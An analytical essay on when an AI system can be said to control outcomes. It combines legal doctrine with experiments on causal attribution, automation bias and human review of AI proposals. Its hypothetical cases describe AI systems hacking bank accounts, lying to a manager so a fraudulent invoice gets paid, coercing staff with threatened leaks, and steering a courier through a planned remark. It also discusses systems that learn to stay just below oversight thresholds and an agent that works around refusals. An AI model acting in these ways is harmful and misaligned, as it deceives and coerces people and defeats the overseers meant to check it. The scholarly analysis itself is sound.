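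The analogy is weaker when nobody intended the harm. In innocent agency, a guilty person uses a blameless one to commit the crime, whereas CreatorBot's user only wanted a report. Even with evidence that CreatorBot pursued its goal relentlessly, a court would still have to decide whether a developer had designed it to do so, had carelessly allowed it, or could not reasonably have known. That evidence would help show how the developer built the system, and Yao's log would help show what the user authorised, so a court might well want both.

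### Who caused the bank hack?

Courts often appeal to common sense about causes, so it matters how people judge these cases. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a man, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much Brown and the AI had each caused the losses.

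The second experiment varied who chose what. Between 52 and 56 people read each version.

| Who chose the goal and the means | Causal rating for the user | Causal rating for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose both | 82 | 62 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 51 | 80 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 |

Participants saw Brown as the main cause when he ordered the hack, even though the AI carried it out, but they saw the AI as the main cause when it chose to hack the bank. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

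The but-for test cannot explain the first row. Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each contribution, and gave almost the same answer for the user (24) as for the AI (22). They thought both were about equally necessary but still rated the user as much more of a cause, which would make sense if they thought Brown controlled the AI. But the story in which he ordered the hack also called him "a malicious user", and the other stories did not, so the ratings may partly reflect how bad he seemed.

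The third experiment swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instructions and a human hacked the bank. Ratings of the human rose. A human who hacked the bank following detailed instructions scored 84, compared with 62 for an AI that did the same. When the hacker chose the means, a human scored about 92 and an AI 80. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse.

They connect their results with a model of blame that the psychologist Mark Alicke published in 2000. Alicke distinguished three kinds of personal control:

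- Volitional behaviour control: whether the person acted freely and on purpose.
- Causal control: how much the act contributed to the outcome, including how close it was to the outcome and whether it was enough to produce it.
- Volitional outcome control: whether the person wanted and foresaw the outcome.

An AI that hacks a bank on Brown's orders has a lot of causal control, but people may think it had little choice and no purpose of its own. If it decides on its own to hack the bank, it seems to have all three kinds of control, while Brown neither wanted nor expected a hack. This fits the pattern of ratings, although Carro and Lagnado did not measure how much control participants thought the AI and Brown each had.

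Alicke also argued that blame can come first and distort judgments of control. In one of his earlier experiments, people read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home. They rated him as more of a cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present, although the driving was the same. The word "malicious" could have had a similar effect on ratings of Brown.

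Two further experiments give another reason not to treat these ratings as measures of control. In one, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had skipped security tests. In the other, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the means, each change lowered the user's rating. Describing the AI as two parts lowered it from 51 to 25, although the user made the same request and had no less power over what followed. A developer could therefore make its customers seem less responsible by describing its product as several components.

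### An AI acting through a person

Suppose an AI assistant falsely tells a manager that the legal department has approved an invoice, and the manager pays a fraudster. The manager is an innocent agent who doesn't know that the approval is missing. The assistant does know, and by choosing what to report, it decides whether the payment happens. In Roxin's terms, this looks like control through another person's mistake.

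This does not mean the assistant has committed fraud, because it is not a person a court can convict. If an operator set it up to lie, the operator is the principal and has acted through both the assistant and the manager. If nobody meant it to lie, there may be no principal, although the company that supplied it might still have to pay compensation. An AI can therefore control a harmful outcome even when no person is guilty of a crime.

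Whether deceiving someone counts as controlling what they do can depend on the kind of lie. In 1983 West Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a man who had convinced a woman that he came from the star Sirius and that she would wake up in a new body if she ended her present life. She attempted suicide and survived. The court upheld his conviction for attempted murder, committed through the woman herself, because he had hidden from her that she would really die. Legal scholars disagree about lies that affect only a person's reasons for dying, such as a false promise to die together.

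An assistant could get a manager to sign a contract by saying it is a holiday form, so the manager would not know what they were signing. Or it could invent a rival bidder, so the manager would understand the contract but have a false reason to sign it. The second lie might succeed just as often as the first, so we could not distinguish them by their success rates.

Coercion raises a similar problem. The International Criminal Court noted in Katanga's case that people acting under coercion or by mistake will usually have a full or partial defence. But suppose an AI threatens to publish managers' private emails unless they falsify the accounts, and 95 out of 100 do so. Few courts would excuse the managers because of such a threat. A lawyer who found control only where the coerced person had a defence would therefore say the AI only influenced them, even though it has a great deal of control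 if control is measured by how often it succeeds.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which features of manipulation make people hold the manipulated person less responsible. They ran seven experiments with 480 participants each. In one story, a tourist on top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, which kills a man.

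The first experiment compared full manipulation with an accidental cause, such as a pigeon dropping a nut. The other six added one feature at a time to the tourist or their counterpart in the other stories. Participants rated the businessman's responsibility from 1 to 7 on a scale that combined questions about causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame.

| Feature added to the first person in the chain | Effect on the second person's responsibility |
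|---|---|
| Being human | No significant effect |
| Acting on purpose | No significant effect |
| Foreseeing what the second person would do | No significant effect |
| Intending what the second person did | Fell from 4.93 to 4.53 |
| Intending the death | Fell from 5.44 to 4.87 |
| Bypassing the second person's reasoning | Fell from 5.42 to 3.63 |

The last two rows cover stories in which the second person also meant to kill. Bypassing had by far the largest effect. In the version with bypassing, the tourist drops a pill containing a drug that makes the businessman want to kill, while in the version without it, the tourist drops a nut, knowing that the businessman would rather kill Cedric than be scalded by the splash.

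Part of the effect of intentions may be unrelated to manipulation. In several experiments, the businessman's intentions also lowered ratings of the tourist, whom he could not have influenced. People seem to divide responsibility between two people who want the same thing, whichever of them acts first. The manipulator's effect on ratings of the manipulated person was clearly larger than the reverse effect only in the experiments with bypassing.

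When participants were asked about free will and causation separately, bypassing lowered their ratings of the businessman's free will from 5.23 to 2.78, but lowered their ratings of how far he had caused the death only from 5.66 to 4.57, still above the middle of the scale. They tended to think that the drugged man had caused the death, but not freely. A manager who pays a false invoice falls between the man with the nut and the drugged man, because he still reasons for himself, but from a false premise that the assistant gave him.

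## Cases that divide the definitions, and objections to a single line

The conditions for control agree about an AI that shuts a valve because it wants the water to stop. They disagree when a person has the last word, when several parties contribute, or when the outcome lies at the end of a long chain of events. Five invented cases bring out the disagreements:

- Reviewer: an AI proposes whether to pay or refuse each invoice, and a human reviewer approves 99 proposals in 100. The AI's reward depends only on whether its proposals match the company's rules, whatever the reviewer does with them.
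- Vote: an AI has one of five votes on a committee that decides by majority, and votes for the result it wants.
- Election: a chatbot earns a point for each user who votes for candidate A. It wins over one in 100 of ten million voters, and A wins by less than that.
- Sentence: an AI foresees events so well that one harmless remark sets off a fragile chain leading to the result it chose.
- Five agents: each of five AI agents does one step in preparing a file. Together they publish a confidential customer list, which would have stayed private if any one of them had not acted.

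| Condition | Reviewer | Vote | Election | Sentence | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference: without the AI's act, the outcome would not have happened | Unknown | Only if the others split 2–2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each agent |
| Robustness: the act would still have worked in other circumstances | Unknown | No | No | No for the remark, yes for the AI | No |
| Power to ensure the outcome and to prevent it | Neither | Neither | Both, but only in a close race | Both, if its forecasts are right | Each can prevent, none can ensure |
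| Aim: the AI acted to get the outcome | No | Yes | At votes, not at the result | Yes | No |
| Hard for people to resist | Unknown | Nobody to resist | No, for the average voter | No | Nobody to resist |
| No free human choice afterwards | Depends on how the reviewer decides | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Deference or agreement

Suppose the AI is right about 99 invoices in 100. Gita works out each answer for herself and is always right, so she approves the 99 correct proposals and overrides the wrong one. Hugh approves proposals without reading them, but hits the wrong button once in every 100. Both approve 99% of the proposals.

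An intervention would show the difference between Gita and Hugh, as with the manager who never opened the recommendations. If the company reversed all the AI's proposals, Gita's decisions would stay the same, but Hugh would approve 99% of the reversed proposals too.

An approval rate is more informative alongside the AI's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the two, since a person who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing its work. If the AI gets 5 of 100 invoices wrong and the reviewer overrides only one proposal, at least four mistakes get through.

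Another method is to ask for the reviewer's own judgment before showing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer anything about reliance when the two judgments already match, so they look at cases where the judgments differ. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice. They switched to the AI's side of a key threshold 67 times, abandoning a wrong answer in 29 cases and a right one in 38. So the advice reversed about 12% of their judgments, however often they agreed with it. But having to answer first may make people think harder than they usually would, since a reviewer like Hugh would have to read the invoice before answering.

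Planting errors in ordinary work avoids that problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using its coding tool, which asks for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The tool's real users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them.

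Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, which matters because *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, when experts did tasks like those in their jobs. But experts can still show this bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

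The way a reviewer works can also change while the approval rate stays the same. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention and skill that the job requires. Someone who starts out like Gita could end up like Hugh, still approving 99%. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. Counting only refusals would miss much of those users' oversight.

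How easily Hugh can resist a proposal depends partly on the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If approving a proposal takes one click and overriding it requires a written explanation, Hugh still has the power to override it but has more reason not to.

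### When a score is a decision

Whether someone like Hugh counts as making the decision is also a question in European law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring that a person be able to override a high-risk system, not merely be present. This mainly requires that the person have control, and Hugh could override any proposal. Under the Article, however, systems should also help people stay alert to automation bias.

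British data protection law sets a closer test of whether the person exercises control, treating a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a recruiting manager who reads the applications a tool has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections count as automated, even though a person clicked the button. So the same manager, using the same tool, may decide some applications but not others.

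In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. The court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) welcomes the ruling but points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does, and that a credit agency cannot know in advance which will apply.

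That result is less strange if control depends on how people respond, as it does with Gita and Hugh. A more serious difficulty is that a high refusal rate is ambiguous in the same way as a high approval rate, since a bank that investigated every applicant might independently refuse nearly all those with low scores.

### One vote of five

If the other four committee members are equally likely to vote either way, their votes can combine in 16 ways. The AI's vote decides the outcome in the six combinations where the others split 2–2. When the AI votes yes, the proposal passes in 11 of the 16, but in five of those it would have passed even if the AI had voted no.

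If an AI is one of five voters and votes in favour, a 3–2 result gives it the highest possible degree of responsibility, 1, because the result depended on its vote. A 5–0 result gives it 1/3. In both cases the AI lacked the power to ensure or prevent the result, because the test of power requires that it could have guaranteed the outcome however the others voted. The difference test starts instead from how the others actually voted.

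The AI also meets the condition about later human choices, because once all five members have voted, the committee's rule determines the result and leaves nothing to decide. But this is weak evidence of control, since it is equally true of the other four members.

An AI can have more power than its single vote suggests. If two members always copied it, it would in effect have three votes and could ensure or prevent any decision. Giving a second seat to a similar AI could also sway the human members. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed an AI's advice more often when they saw that its separate outputs agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time either way. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people's answers matched a unanimous panel of AI advisers 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the task, but the majority of the most divided panel only 53% to 67%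 of the time.

### One point in a close election

Suppose A wins by 5,030,000 votes to 4,970,000. Without the chatbot, 100,000 of A's voters would have chosen B, and A would have lost by 4,930,000 to 5,070,000. The chatbot changed who won by changing only one vote in 100.

The chatbot's effect on the result also depended on how close the race was. If A's support without the chatbot was equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55%, a one-point gain would change the winner only when that support was between 49% and 50%, or one time in ten. An operator with reliable polls could choose to use the chatbot only in close races, and would then change the winner in a much larger share of them. If A's support was certain to be between 49% and 50%, the chatbot could ensure A's victory by campaigning and prevent it by staying silent.

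The chatbot aimed at each vote but not at A's victory. It earns points for votes, so it would keep campaigning even if A's victory were guaranteed. Under a definition that requires an aim, the change of government would be a side effect, even though it is the outcome most people would worry about.

### A remark about a café

In the hypothetical case of the harmless sentence, an AI wants a rival company's bid to miss a noon deadline. It mentions to a dispatcher at a courier firm that a nearby café has reopened. The dispatcher goes there, meets an old colleague and gets back late. The courier leaves late too, finds a drawbridge raised, and delivers the bid at 12:04.

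If each of five links in this chain would survive 80% of small changes in the circumstances, the whole chain would survive only about 33% of them (0.8⁵), so the remark is a sensitive cause. But suppose the AI could have chosen from 20 remarks, each with an independent 33% chance of working, and could foresee which would work. The chance that none would work is about 0.03% (0.67²⁰), so the AI would almost always succeed. If it had to choose one remark without that foresight, it would succeed only 33% of the time.

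*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) gives a formal account of how causation can weaken along a chain, such as the one from the lit match to the insurance executive's suicide. On such an account, the remark about the café would be a weak cause of the late bid. That seems right about the remark but leaves out the AI's part in choosing it. The bid was also late in the way the AI had planned, unlike the case in which Louis meant to kill his uncle and happened to run him over unknowingly.

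### Five agents and one leak

In the customer list case, one agent collects the records, another merges them, a third removes the confidentiality label while tidying the file, a fourth converts its format and a fifth posts it online. Each agent could have prevented the leak by not acting, so each is a but-for cause. No committee member, by contrast, could prevent a decision that the other four supported.

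No single agent could ensure the leak. If each agent independently does its step 90% of the time, the other four will all do theirs only about 66% of the time. The agents have full control only as a group, and the group has no aim, since each agent would do its step whether or not the list was going to get out. Whoever connected the agents may have had the power to ensure the leak and to prevent it, perhaps without knowing it.

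Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes placing responsibility as far down the chain as possible. Under his "Downstream Principle", whoever receives something decides whether to use it. An agent that acts on a language model's suggestion is therefore responsible for accepting it, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility. This partly matches ordinary judgments. When Carro and Lagnado split the bank-hacking AI into a language model and the tool that carried out its plan, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the language model.

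In the leak, the principle would pick out the agent that posted the list. But another agent had already removed the label, so the last agent was less likely than the first to notice the problem. The last agent in a chain can stop what follows, but it may not have the information to judge when it should.

### Combining the conditions

Since no condition gives a convincing answer in all five cases, a definition might require two together.

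If control requires an outcome to be both robust and aimed at, the AI that made the remark has control, as long as we test the AI's success rate and not the remark's. This definition excludes lucky accidents and robust causes with no aim, such as a meteor. It also excludes the chatbot's effect on the election and all five agents. More awkwardly, it excludes the AI that Hugh obeys, because that AI gains nothing from his decisions. If the company began rewarding the AI for each invoice Hugh paid, the AI would count as having control, although Hugh would be no more obedient than before.

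Requiring an influence to be both aimed and hard to resist comes closer to what people usually mean by manipulation. It would cover a chatbot that waits until a reviewer is exhausted before proposing a payment it wants. None of the five cases clearly qualifies as described. The election chatbot aims to change votes, but the average voter could easily resist it, and the dispatcher could easily have stayed at his desk. The combined requirement protects people's ability to choose, so it does not help when an AI gets its way without pressuring anyone.

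A third option is to require that the AI made a difference and that no free human choice followed. This is closer to the criminal law's rule about later choices. It covers the AI whose vote decided a 3–2 result, and each of the five agents. It might also cover the AI that Hugh obeys, if clicking without reading does not count as a choice. A practical advantage is that it needs no evidence about the AI's aims. But it excludes the remark about the café, which is the case with the most planning. It also gives each agent as much control over the leak as if it had acted alone.

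The election chatbot does not control the result under any of these combinations. Anyone who thinks it does would have to count a fragile influence as control, or treat the result as the AI's aim when the AI aimed only at the votes that produced it.

### Staying just below the line

One objection to any fixed line is that developers could train systems to stay just below it. Suppose a regulator decides that an AI controls a reviewer who approves more than 95% of its proposals. Hugh, a reviewer, approves 990 of 1,000 proposals. The company then has the AI add 43 absurd proposals, which Hugh rejects. His approval rate falls to 990 out of 1,043, or 94.9%, although he treats the original proposals exactly as before.

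This can happen without anyone intending it. A system that gets more reward by influencing people and is penalized only above the line has an incentive to get as close to the line as it can. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, found that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond the task. One person kept refusing an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the person could not tell whether it was still within the limit.

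Companies can also benefit from how they describe a process. The ICO found that most of the employers it dealt with regarded their recruitment tools as supporting decisions, when the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. The employers may have sincerely believed their description. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the EU court in the SCHUFA case saw a "risk of circumventing" the law if a score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision.

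A sliding scale would reduce the reward for stopping just short of a line. With a fixed line and a fine of £10,000, the 43 absurd proposals would save the company £10,000. If the company instead paid £100 for each percentage point of approval, the same proposals would save it about £410. But it would still gain something by distorting the measure. Some legal questions, such as whether a defendant is guilty, also need a yes or no answer.

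It would help more if the regulator planted its own wrong proposals and counted how many Hugh caught, because the absurd ones would then make no difference. The regulator would have to keep changing the planted errors and keep them out of the AI's training, or the AI might learn to recognise them. The law could also rely on a broad standard such as "meaningful" involvement, which is harder to train a system to get around but gives honest companies less idea of what they have to do.

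None of these remedies deals with a small effect on a very large number of people. The election chatbot would fall below any plausible limit on how much an AI may influence one person, even though no one trained it to.

### One line or several

Another objection is that manipulation, responsibility and impact need different lines. The leak of the customer list had a large impact, but nobody manipulated anyone. If the election chatbot used only honest arguments, it changed the government without manipulating any voters. A chatbot that lies to one pensioner has manipulated him even if the effect on everyone else is tiny.

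People also use more than one criterion when they make moral judgments. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) cites research by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that judgments of how wrong an act was depend largely on what the person believed and wanted, while judgments about punishment also depend on what the act caused. A definition of manipulation might therefore give most weight to the AI's aim and how the influence works, while a measure of impact might give most weight to how much the world changed.

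One reply is that manipulation, responsibility and impact share a core, such as making a difference, and that each adds its own conditions. But responsibility may not require making a difference, since either of two fires can be responsible for destroying a house that the other would have destroyed anyway. The three terms would then share only the requirement of some causal part in the outcome, which is influence.

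A stronger, practical reply is that a single line would let a regulator test a system once and let a developer know what to avoid. That advantage is real, but it comes from using the same measurements, which different bodies can do without reaching the same verdict. A company could report how often Hugh catches planted errors, and a court and a data protection regulator could use that figure to answer different questions.

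### A free choice that someone else foresaw

In criminal law, an informed adult's free choice normally ends an earlier person's responsibility. Judges developed that rule for people with roughly similar abilities to influence one another. In the 2026 experiments, AI systems moved opinions further than elite debaters did, and a system with enough foresight could go further still. The dispatcher was free to stay at his desk, but his choice to leave was a step in the AI's plan, and the AI chose its remark because it knew he would leave.

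Defenders of the rule can answer that being predictable does not make someone unfree. Murray and Lombrozo cite research in which people distinguished perfect prediction from manipulation, and in their own experiments foresight alone had no significant effect. This is a good defence of the view that the dispatcher acted freely, but it does not show that the AI's part ends with his choice. Two parties can both be responsible for the same outcome, as the German court held in the Cat King case.

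The courts have also made exceptions that they could extend. In *R v Field*, the victim's decision to drink was uninformed because he did not know the defendant's purpose, and the dispatcher likewise did not know the purpose of the remark about the café. The nephew who suggests a cruise, hoping that the ship will sink, does not seem to be carrying out a plan to kill, largely because he has no idea whether the ship will sink. If he could foresee the sinking, suggesting the cruise would look much more like murder.

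Burgess would presumably still stress the receiver's choice, since on his account the person who catches a ball decides whether to catch it. This argument is stronger when the receiver can judge what is coming. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that an AI's mistakes get harder to detect as it becomes more capable, because its output is more convincing.

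Training may help people judge AI advice, but the evidence is mixed. Kahn and colleagues found that 236 US military cadets at West Point were less prone to automation bias than members of the public in a target identification task. However, NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given GPT-4o advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given advice without errors.

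The law could keep trusting people's later choices when those choices still depend partly on the people themselves. To test this, researchers could have an AI seek one decision from half of a group and the opposite decision from the other half. If 95% of each half made the decision the AI sought, at least 90% of the group would have gone along with it either way. If only 60% of each half did, the share who would have gone along either way could be as low as 20%. It would be hard to say that an AI with the 95% result had left the decision to people, even if each of them felt free. A court would still have to choose a cutoff above which it no longer trusted their choices, and a developer could then train a system to stay just below it.
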